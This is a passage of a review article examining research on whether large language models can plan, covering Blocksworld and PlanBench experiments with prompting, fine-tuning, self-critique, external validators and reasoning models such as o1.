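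The researchers tested GPT-4, its successor GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In their first experiment, they tested each prompt on the kind of problem it was written for. Including reasoning in the examples made no meaningful difference except on the narrowest class of problems, where, they said, basic pattern matching was enough.

That experiment changes the prompt and the problems together, so a second one held the problems fixed. It used 261 problems of the kind the stacking prompt covers, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks. These are about as easy as planning gets. If A, B and C are on the table and the goal is A on B on C, the only shortest plan is pick-up(B), stack(B, C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B). A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, and the solver only has to work out the order of the blocks. These are the percentages of valid plans:

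| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Blocksworld algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking examples, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

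The "plans only" rows are controls, with solved examples but no reasoning, and they show that examples alone helped GPT-4 little. Adding the algorithm to general examples raised its score from 6% to 51%, and adding the stacking method to stacking examples raised it from 9% to 59%. But with state tracking, GPT-4 solved only two more of the 261 problems, and Claude solved about 31 fewer.

The Blocksworld algorithm is a far more general prompt than the stacking prompt, yet GPT-4 solved 134 problems with it, against 155 with the stacking prompt, and Claude did considerably better with the general version. These figures don't support the claim by Stechly and colleagues that only the most specific prompt came near the full improvement. However, when every block is already on the table, the first half of the algorithm is unnecessary, and the rest is almost the same as the stacking prompt. On problems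 that began with towers to take apart, the algorithm gave no such advantage. So GPT-4 could follow a written procedure for choosing actions when the procedure was short, but it gained very little from being shown how to check its actions.

Stechly and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. With five samples, GPT-4-Turbo's score on the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude's rose by two points. Usually all five answers were different, so none was the most common. The researchers attribute this to the huge number of possible plans. But these problems have only one shortest plan, so when five answers all differ, at least four are wrong or contain needless moves.

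### Stacks taller than the examples

The stacking prompt's examples have two and three blocks. As towers grew taller than that, accuracy dropped steeply for all three models with every prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting stopped helping after a few extra blocks. The planner Fast Downward solved every problem. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the procedure and were matching new problems to the pattern of the examples.

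A falling curve is not enough to establish that, because occasional slips also produce one, in line with *p*^*L*, even in a system that has learned the procedure perfectly. Nouha Dziri and others had made this argument about language models in 2023. The effect is large even for small error rates:

| Accuracy per step | 4 steps (3 blocks) | 38 steps (20 blocks) | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
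| 95% | 81% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% | 90% |

To test this explanation, Stechly and colleagues turned to arithmetic, where they could check every possible step. They generated nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), which a solver simplifies from the inside out: 5 + 1 = 6, then 9 − 6 = 3, then 3/3 = 1. Every number in the calculation is between 1 and 9, so only 118 different operations can occur (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions). Five models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right, yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell as the expressions grew from 1 operation to 29. The researchers concluded that accumulating error could not be the cause, and that the model must have failed to learn the algorithm from the examples.

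The test is ingenious, but it measures only part of a step. In a long expression, the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly, and it can make mistakes there even with perfect arithmetic. An error in 5% of steps would produce an average accuracy of 51% over chains of 1 to 29 operations, and GPT-4-Turbo averaged 50.4% with worked examples. Very different curves can have the same average, so this doesn't prove that small slips caused GPT-4-Turbo's errors, but the 118 correct answers don't rule that out. A better test would have given the model a long expression and asked for one step.

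GPT-4-Turbo's scores on this task and two others also make it doubtful that learning from examples was the difficulty:

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 56.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | 56.1% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 98.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8% | 48.2% | – |

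In the last-letters task, the model has to join the final letters of up to 20 words. On all three tasks, it did about as well reasoning step by step without examples as it did with worked examples, and mistakes in the examples hardly mattered. It had evidently already learned these methods. In Blocksworld, by contrast, "Let's think step by step" barely helped and a written method helped a lot, so the arithmetic result may not explain much about why stacking blocks was difficult.

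Coin flips are a partial exception to the failure on longer problems. Each prompt describes a coin that starts heads up and lists people who do or do not flip it, and the model must determine whether it is still heads up. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. But the task requires little more than determining whether the number of flips is odd, and guessing would score 50%. On the last-letters task, accuracy on long lists fell back to the level without chain-of-thought prompting, though the answers still contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues see this as evidence that the prompts change the style of an answer without teaching a procedure. The same errors could equally occur if a model has learned the procedure but makes errors keeping track of its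 position in the list.

### Prompts that show a search

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, thought this pessimism was premature. A chain-of-thought example goes straight to the answer, so it doesn't show the model how to abandon a bad move. Sel and Jin had previously worked on Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), in which the examples explore an option, reach a dead end and go back. In the new version, AoT+, the examples repeat the full state of the problem every few actions, because the researchers had found that models lost track of it. The examples also replace human hints about where to search with random detours taken from failed attempts, and always end with the last steps of a successful attempt.

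GPT-4's score on Blocksworld rose from 35% to 82%, slightly above the 78% that people had achieved in 2023. On Logistics it rose from 14% to 80%. An appendix separates the effects of the changes. These are the percentages for several models, with "Claude" as the paper names it:

| Prompt | GPT-4, Blocksworld | Claude, Blocksworld | Llama 3.1 405B, Blocksworld | GPT-4, Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
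| Chain of thought | 35 | 43 | 25 | 14 |
| AoT (search with backtracking) | 45 | 66 | 35 | 24 |
| AoT with random detours | 44 | 67 | 35 | 24 |
| AoT with restated states | 84 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| AoT+ (both changes) | 82 | 82 | 77 | 80 |

Backtracking raised GPT-4's score on Blocksworld by ten points, and restating the state raised it by nearly forty more. Claude gained more from backtracking. Random detours made almost no difference for any model, which suggests that the quality of the demonstrated search didn't matter much. Small models benefited least, and Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 4% to 5% on Blocksworld.

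Restating the state helped surprisingly much, given that the 2023 prompt also did so after every action and gained only eight instances. The two prompts use different notation. The older one lists every fact, including which blocks are clear, whereas AoT+ compresses a whole configuration into a line such as "A on table, D on B on table". A difference in the examples matters much more for interpreting the result. The AoT+ prompt for Blocksworld contains six solved problems, and five of the solutions move every block to the table before building the goal. One solution even includes the remark that everything is now on the table and the blocks only need stacking in sequence. The prompt thus contains the general method for the whole domain. It shows very little search, since only two of the six examples backtrack, each after a single impossible move.

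The Logistics prompt also gives a procedure that solves any instance of the domain, though not efficiently. The procedure is to sort the packages into those that must go to another city and those that needn't, then deliver them one at a time.

Sel and colleagues describe their results as evidence of latent planning abilities that the right prompt can activate. The model did execute the recipe, usually without an error and with no outside help, which GPT-4 had not managed before, but it didn't have to discover the recipe. The researchers took their set-up from the 2023 study, whose Blocksworld instances have three to five blocks, and the examples have four. The scores therefore don't measure performance on towers larger than the examples, where the stacking prompt had failed. The baseline was also weak. GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers on Blocksworld averaged 67 tokens, about enough for a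 bare plan of half a dozen actions, while its AoT+ answers averaged 313.

Stechly and colleagues had objected that more specific prompts take more human labour to write for each kind of problem. By October 2026 researchers were automating this work too. *RLPE* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts for another, the solver. The prompt-writing model is given ten of the solver's attempts at PlanBench puzzles, and its reward is based on the solver's accuracy with the new prompt. Any solution method in the prompt then comes from the prompt-writing model rather than from a person or the solver itself.

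### Hundreds of solved examples, and fine-tuning

*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested many-shot prompting, which fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of solved problems. The planner Fast Downward produced the solutions, and the prompts did not explain how to find them. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, then leveled off or fell as more were added. GPT-4-Turbo started near zero and peaked at 43% with 200 examples.

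These prompts leave out the rules. Each example is only a PDDL problem and its plan, so a model has to infer what `pick-up` requires from the examples or remember it from training. The test is therefore a poor measure of reasoning from stated rules, which the renamed domains were meant to isolate. The group did not test renaming. The missing rules may also explain why GPT-4-Turbo started near zero.

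The wording of the problems also affected accuracy. On PlanBench's own three-block instances, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% with the Arizona group's English prompt and 60% when the same problems were written in PDDL. With the English prompt, GPT-4-Turbo solved 49% of the three-block instances, 32% of those with four blocks and 23% of those with five. In 2023, GPT-4 had seemed to do about as well on problems with long solutions as on those with short ones, but that pattern, if real, did not carry over to GPT-4-Turbo.

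Fine-tuning worked much better than any prompt. The researchers trained a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on up to 25,500 Blocksworld problems with their shortest plans, and tested it inside and outside the range of sizes it had trained on:

| Training problems | Test problems | Valid plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 3–7 blocks | 96.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–9 blocks | 81.6% |
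| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–20 blocks | 34.2% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | 8–20 blocks | 67.0% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 1–2 packages | 99.8% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 3–5 packages | 10.8% |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 3–5 packages | 63.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the same model solved 12% of the small Blocksworld problems even with 70 examples in its prompt. In 2023, GPT-3 reached only 20% after fine-tuning on about a thousand examples. A language model can learn to write valid Blocksworld plans from solutions, without any explanation of how to find them.

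Bohnet and colleagues present their work as a positive answer to Stechly and colleagues on whether models generalize, and their results on slightly larger problems support this. But when the number of blocks roughly triples, the share of problems solved falls from 96.3% to 34.2%, which is too steep a drop for accumulated small errors to explain. Under the *p*^*L* formula, if accuracy per action stayed the same, the plans for the larger problems would have to be about 28 times as long. In Logistics, the number of packages also roughly triples, but plans would have to be many hundreds of times as long to explain the fall from 99.8% to 10.8%. The model's accuracy per action must therefore have dropped on problems larger than those it was trained on. This is better evidence for Stechly and colleagues' claim than their own arithmetic test.

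The group's error analysis fits this. When the model trained on small problems failed on large ones, it mostly broke a rule early in the plan, perhaps because the size was unfamiliar. The researchers also noticed that illegal "stack" and "unstack" actions never occurred at the same step number. The rules of the domain explain this better than the training-data bias they suspected. The hand starts empty, so every odd-numbered action has to take hold of a block and every even-numbered action has to release one.

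### Training on checked steps

The progression proof, which showed models how to check each action, was nearly useless as a prompt. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) used much the same idea in a training method called PDDL-Instruct. In the first stage, the model learns from correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action is allowed or which condition it violates. In the second, it writes its own plans as chains of states and actions. VAL checks each step, and the model trains on the results, for up to 15 rounds. The model gets no feedback during the final test.

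The group tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of three domains. The scores are percentages of valid plans:

| Model and training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B, explained plans only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B, checked steps only | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 94 | 64 | 79 |
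| GPT-4, untrained | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4, both | 91 | 59 | 78 |

Llama-3-8B reached 64% on Mystery Blocksworld when VAL's feedback included the condition an action had violated, but only 49% when the feedback showed just whether the action was valid.

Here people give the model general guidance and don't tell it to put the blocks on the table first. It learns to verify preconditions and apply effects, as a validator does in any domain, although its training data also include complete solutions from which it could pick up domain-specific habits. Verma and colleagues argue that the method improves planning in a domain-general way because scores rose in all three domains. The results don't establish that, because the paper only compares scores on those three domains and doesn't train the model on some domains and test it on a new one. The paper also doesn't report separate scores for small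 and large problems, so it is unclear whether accuracy would collapse as it did for the fine-tuned Gemini.

The Mystery Blocksworld result is the most interesting, because an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 1% to 64% on problems whose names give no help. It still scored 30 points below its 94% on ordinary Blocksworld, which has the same structure. The gap is smaller when measured per action, since for a six-action plan, 94% corresponds to about 99% accuracy per action and 64% to about 93%.

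*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) extends this kind of training by teaching models to recover after a failed step. Its Blocksworld problems have 3 to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 actions. It also repeats the claim that standard models and chain-of-thought prompting "fail reliably on instances beyond a few blocks", citing work from 2023 and 2024. By July 2026 that claim was out of date, since the best models could solve instances with hundreds of blocks.

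### Sliding tiles

The 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid with one empty space, has no solution procedure as simple as the one a prompt can supply for Blocksworld. A solver often has to move a tile out of its correct place to make progress. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, and did not allow them to write and run code. One prompt contained only the rules and a request for the moves. A chain-of-thought prompt added three solved puzzles, with the board restated after every move. An AoT prompt showed the same three puzzles solved by search, with each possible move scored by the total distance of the tiles from their goal positions.

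GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with chain-of-thought examples and 30% with the search prompt, though the last two scores differ by only four puzzles. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone, but did worse with either set of examples and often declined to answer or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle across all three conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Most failures were illegal moves, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the empty space.

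The prompts supplied a search method in a form that would rarely work. Their three examples take 3, 5 and 6 moves. Every move brings a tile closer to its place, and none of the searches has to backtrack. A model that copied these examples would always choose a move that brings a tile closer, and on a typical puzzle it would soon reach a position where no such move leads toward a solution.

The researchers then let the models retry failed puzzles up to three times, starting from the last legal position. When given the search prompt, a description of the error, and the length of the shortest solution, GPT-5-Thinking raised its total to 68%. The puzzles it solved took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average. Not all of the benefit from retrying came from the feedback, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did at least as well when they got the unfinished puzzle back with no comment, each reaching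 18%.

In a final experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal ones, which removed the most common cause of failure, but they still solved none of the problems. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. However, each request showed the model only the current board and the previous move, and asked for a single number in reply. The model had no other record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't recognize a position from five moves earlier or continue a plan it had already begun.

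## Plans checked by the model itself and by an outside validator (2023-2025)

A common defence of language models in 2023 was that a single attempt understates what they can do. Checking a plan takes much less work than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still notice its errors and correct them over several rounds. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) doubted this in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* They argued that if a model retrieves text resembling what it has read, the computational difficulty of a task does not affect how well it does, so there is no reason to expect it to check plans better than it writes them.

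### Two sources of feedback

Self-critique uses one model in two roles:

1. The model receives the rules and the problem, and writes a complete plan.
2. A second prompt shows the same model the rules, the problem and the plan, and asks whether the plan is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it.
3. If the model approves the plan, the loop stops and that plan is the answer. Otherwise a program adds the criticism to a prompt containing all the earlier attempts, and the model writes a new plan.

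With validator feedback, VAL checks the plan instead of the model. The next prompt then includes the first illegal action and its missing preconditions, or the unmet goals if every action was legal. In the Arizona State group's experiments, the self-checking and validator loops both stopped after 15 rounds.

In the three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. Suppose a model proposes to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. VAL would report that the third action is illegal because A is not clear. But the mistake came earlier, since C had to move before B went on top of it. Inserting "unstack C from A" at the third step would not repair the plan, because by then B is on C, so the model still has some planning to do after it receives the error message.

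### What validator feedback added

In their 2023 study of GPT-4, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 instances from each domain that GPT-4 had failed, and gave it VAL's feedback:

| Domain | Repaired within 15 rounds (of 50) | Average rounds, repaired instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 41 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 | 7.0 |

These figures cover only problems that GPT-4 had already failed, so its overall success rate with feedback is higher. On Blocksworld it solved about 34% unaided, and repairing 82% of the rest would bring the total to about 88%. The self-critique study measured the same rate, 88 out of 100, on a new set of instances.

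The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the feedback, because GPT-4 also got up to 15 more attempts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added the missing controls, using 100 instances per domain. In one of them, GPT-4 answered the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback at all, until VAL accepted an answer. These are the percentages solved:

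| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 55 | 0 |
| VAL picks from 15 separate answers | 68 | 9 |
| VAL picks from 25 separate answers | 72 | 14 |
| VAL reports only that the plan is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| VAL names the first error | 87 | 8 |
| VAL names every error | 83 | 6 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly mattered and that most of the gains came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. That fits their results on Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and an arithmetic puzzle, but not on Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error in its plan and 60% when told only that the plan was wrong, a gap too large to be chance in samples of 100. More guesses raised its score from 40% to 68%, and the error messages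 account for most of the remaining gain. So GPT-4 could use a message about a broken precondition to write a better plan, but only when the problem was described in terms of blocks.

The separate answers also show that GPT-4 failed repeatedly on many instances, rather than slipping at random. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve almost every instance, but GPT-4 solved only 68%.

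### GPT-4's plans as starting points for a planner

Even an invalid plan may be close to a valid one. The planner LPG can start from a flawed plan and repair it by local search, changing a little at a time until no flaws remain. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it GPT-4's plans and compared the average number of search steps with those from an empty plan and from a random plan of the same length:

| Domain | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
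| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

GPT-4's plans considerably reduced the searching LPG had to do when the problems used familiar names. When the names were misleading, the plans helped LPG more than random plans did, but no more than having no plan at all. This is consistent with the group's finding that GPT-4 relied on familiar words.

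The Blocksworld saving is weaker evidence that invalid plans help LPG than it seems, because about a third of GPT-4's plans were already valid and should have needed no repair. If LPG spent no steps on those, it averaged about 13.5 on the others, not far below the 15.8 it needed when starting from an empty plan. The finished plans were also longer when LPG started from GPT-4's plans, averaging 10.8 actions compared with 8.5 from an empty plan.

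### Where the guarantee comes from

VAL is sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that breaks the stated rules or misses the goal. Any plan the validator loop returns is therefore correct. A program that chose actions at random would have the same guarantee but would rarely finish, so the model affects only how often the loop succeeds. VAL checks plans only against the domain as written in PDDL, so if the PDDL omits a condition that matters in reality, VAL will approve plans that fail there.

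In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of this division of labour. A language model suggests plans and a set of critics checks them. Hard critics, such as VAL or a program that adds up a travel budget, check correctness, and a plan must pass them to be accepted. Soft critics assess matters such as style or a user's preferences, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt, and can steer the model towards a different kind of plan if it keeps repeating itself.

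In this scheme, the model also translates plans into the formats the critics need and helps experts write the domain rules. People check those rules once per domain and clarify the user's request once per problem. They stay out of the loop because a person who keeps prompting the model until the answer looks right may be doing the planning without noticing.

Anyone with a formal domain could run a planner instead, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that this can take orders of magnitude less computation. They argue for their scheme on problems that are hard to state in a planner's language. On a travel-planning benchmark, they report about six times the baseline performance within ten rounds. The best baseline for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 0.7%, so a sixfold gain would still leave most trips unplanned.

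The proposal includes the strong claim that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". The combined system's success is not evidence for or against this claim, because VAL would reject bad plans whether the model that produced them reasoned well or badly. The claim has to be tested on models working alone.

By 2026 researchers were also using validators to train models, as Verma and colleagues had done with PDDL-Instruct. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's validity check as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) finds the first faulty step and builds a correction for it. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) trains a model to revise specific actions in response to criticism without rewriting the whole plan.

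### GPT-4 as its own critic

Self-critique raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40% to 55% in both Arizona State studies. The abstract of the 2024 paper nevertheless describes a "significant performance collapse". Scores did collapse in other domains, from 16% to 2% on graph colouring and from 4% to zero on Mystery Blocksworld. The conference version, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), limits the statement to "most of our domains". The Blocksworld gain may have had little to do with the criticism, because the loop also gave GPT-4 more attempts.

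The two studies report very different rates of false positives, which are invalid plans that the model accepts. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the loop returned, or 84%. This figure exaggerates GPT-4's weakness as a checker, because the loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan and returns an unapproved plan only after all 15 rounds run out.

For the 2024 paper, Stechly and colleagues used a fixed set of 500 plans, which included correct plans, plans with an illegal action, legal plans that missed the goal, random plans and GPT-4's own. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the invalid plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. It rejected every random plan, so this set makes checking look easier than it is inside the loop, where GPT-4 checks its own plans. Figures in the appendix show that GPT-4 accepted 17 of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself, or 38%. At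 that rate, if its errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of accepting at least one of three invalid plans.

GPT-4 was better at rejecting faulty plans than at explaining what was wrong with them. It had written 40 plans that contained an illegal action. It rejected 25 of them, but it never correctly identified the first illegal action and its missing preconditions. Such incorrect criticism can mislead the next attempt.

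On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite error. It accepted only 0.5% of invalid plans, but it also rejected 100 of the 103 valid ones, so the loop discarded the few correct plans it produced.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict changed little on Blocksworld. The model accepted fewer invalid plans but rejected more valid ones, and the loop solved 53% of the problems. The paper that became the standard citation against self-critique also reports a clear case of it working, on the arithmetic puzzle where a player combines four numbers to make 24. There, the same change raised the accuracy of GPT-4's checking from 87% to 99%, and the loop solved 32% of the puzzles, compared with 3% before and 5% with a single attempt.

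### Google DeepMind's positive result

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) reported large gains without feedback from an outside validator. The main model was an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt contained the domain in PDDL, 16 solved problems and an instruction to write only a plan. The critique prompt repeated the domain and set out a procedure for every action: find its preconditions, check whether they hold, apply the action and write down the resulting state. The model could revise its plan up to ten times.

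These are the percentages solved. The last column shows the same loop with VAL's verdict in place of the model's own:

| Problems | Plan only | Self-critique | Validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics, up to 2 packages | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, up to 8 packages | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
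| Mini-Grid (rooms and keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, its scores rose to 89.3% on the small Blocksworld problems and 37.8% on the renamed ones. For the Blocksworld result, the prompt also included eight worked critiques whose verdicts the researchers had checked against a validator, so the model had a little outside help. Most of the other results used no worked critiques.

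On the small Blocksworld problems, the method also raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld and gained only modestly on Logistics.

An example in the appendix applies the procedure to a problem with five blocks. The ninth action of Gemini's first plan picked up block b2, although b3 was on top of it. The critique identified this error but also included the false claim that b2 was not on the table. The second plan tried to remove b3 first, and failed because b5 was on b3. The third plan reached the goal in six actions but then continued with an attempt to pick up a block from the table when that block was not on the table. Each plan was correctly judged invalid, but Gemini still needed another attempt each time.

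### Stronger models or better prompts

The two groups' experiments differ in the model, the number of solved examples, the language of the problems and the instructions for checking. It would be natural to credit the newer model, but Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with one solved example and Stechly and colleagues' critique templates:

| Problem format and critique | Plan only | With self-critique |
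| --- | --- | --- |
| English, no step-by-step reasoning | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| English, step-by-step reasoning | 20.3 | 29.7 |
| PDDL, no step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| PDDL, step-by-step reasoning | 39.2 | 65.0 |

With the older English prompts, Gemini planned worse than GPT-4 had and gained almost nothing from criticising itself. When the prompts used PDDL and asked for reasoning, the same model gained 26 points from self-criticism.

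A further test on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks measured how parts of the critique prompt affected the score. Gemini scored about 56% without critique and 79.5% with the full critique prompt. Removing the domain rules from the prompt lowered the score to 74.4%, and removing the three-part procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked Gemini to verify the plan by chain of thought, the score was 57.5%, barely higher than without critique.

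Better prompts therefore explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because the same method did nothing for Gemma on Blocksworld. Nobody in these studies tested the new critique prompt on the original GPT-4, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from that model. The older results are still valid for GPT-4 with the particular prompts used. The general claim that language models cannot verify plans does not hold, because Gemini's own verdicts were nearly as useful as VAL's on several sets of problems.

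The renamed problems are the most informative. GPT-4 had rejected nearly every valid plan when the names were misleading, whereas Gemini's self-critique with voting did as well as VAL. Gemini still struggled to find plans for these problems, reaching only 37.3% even with a perfect checker. It seems to have been better at applying unfamiliar rules than at using them to search for plans. This conclusion is tentative, because the names "attack", "feast" and "harmony" had been public since 2023 and may have been in its training data.

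The size of the gains also depends partly on the baseline. Gemini had to write its plans without intermediate reasoning, and could reason only when criticising them. A planning prompt that asked it to track the state from the start might have achieved some of the improvement without a separate critic role. Reasoning models now do much of their checking in the reasoning trace, as they generate it.

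### Agents under a validator in 2026

Developers often build self-correction into agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to act on an environment. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested whether such designs deliver the planning abilities their inventors claim (*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*). They wrote 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them unsolvable, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version of the task. Four models attempted the tasks with six prompting methods and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

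GPT-4o had the best result both ways, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it used step-by-step reasoning to write a complete plan in advance, and 40% when it acted one step at a time. An agent acting step by step could still have read the description, written a whole plan and then carried it out, so the task itself cannot explain the drop. The agents instead acted on unchecked assumptions about the current state, which they looked at before only 7% of their actions. About two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an illegal action.

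Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, did not help any of the four models. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state. It hardly reduced illegal actions, and its rejections used up the limited number of calls, so 15% of runs on solvable tasks timed out. The study restricted its version of Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own drafts, to reporting errors such as unknown names and bad formatting, so this version does not test self-critique in the DeepMind sense.

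The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 were on a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. The retrieval account predicts this behaviour.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each, all well behind the best available by late 2026. The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The study also had only 40 solvable tasks, so it could have missed small or moderate differences between methods.

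Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a validator to block illegal actions before the agent executes them. They leave open whether agents would recover after being blocked. GPT-4's results from 2023 suggest that they often would in familiar domains, but rarely in renamed ones.

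## OpenAI's o1 on the same problems (2024-2025)

Better prompts and validator feedback had improved GPT-4's plans without changing the model, but they helped little when the names in a problem were unfamiliar. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on PlanBench. It solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the renamed ones, but did much worse when problems were larger or had no solution.

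### How a reasoning model differs from a standard one

OpenAI has not published the details of the reinforcement learning that made o1 a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its method for R1, a similar model. As Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam explain in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned to predict text, and repeated four steps:

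1. Take a question whose answer a program can check.
2. Have the model write several attempts, each with a reasoning trace followed by a final answer.
3. Score each attempt by its final answer, whatever the trace contains.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely.

This training doesn't change the network's architecture. R1 still produces one token at a time, and no separate program searches or checks anything while it answers. It writes far more, sometimes over 30 pages for a small problem. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o averaged 9% and o1-preview 45%. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and showed users only a summary.

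The 2022 claim of emergent reasoning was about what a model learns from predicting web text. A reasoning model has also been trained on problems with checked answers, so its successes may not come from web text alone. Classical planning problems would suit this training well, because a program can generate any number of them and VAL can score the attempts. If OpenAI used them, a high score on Blocksworld shows that a network can learn to plan by training on planning problems, which is a different claim.

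The original training still matters, because the fourth step can reinforce only successful attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o, which had solved none of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld instances zero-shot. Practice on those problems would have begun with very few successes, unless the developers started with easier ones or the skill carried over from other tasks.

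### Standard models in September 2024

The group first brought its results for standard models up to date. These are the numbers of valid plans out of 600:

| Model | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
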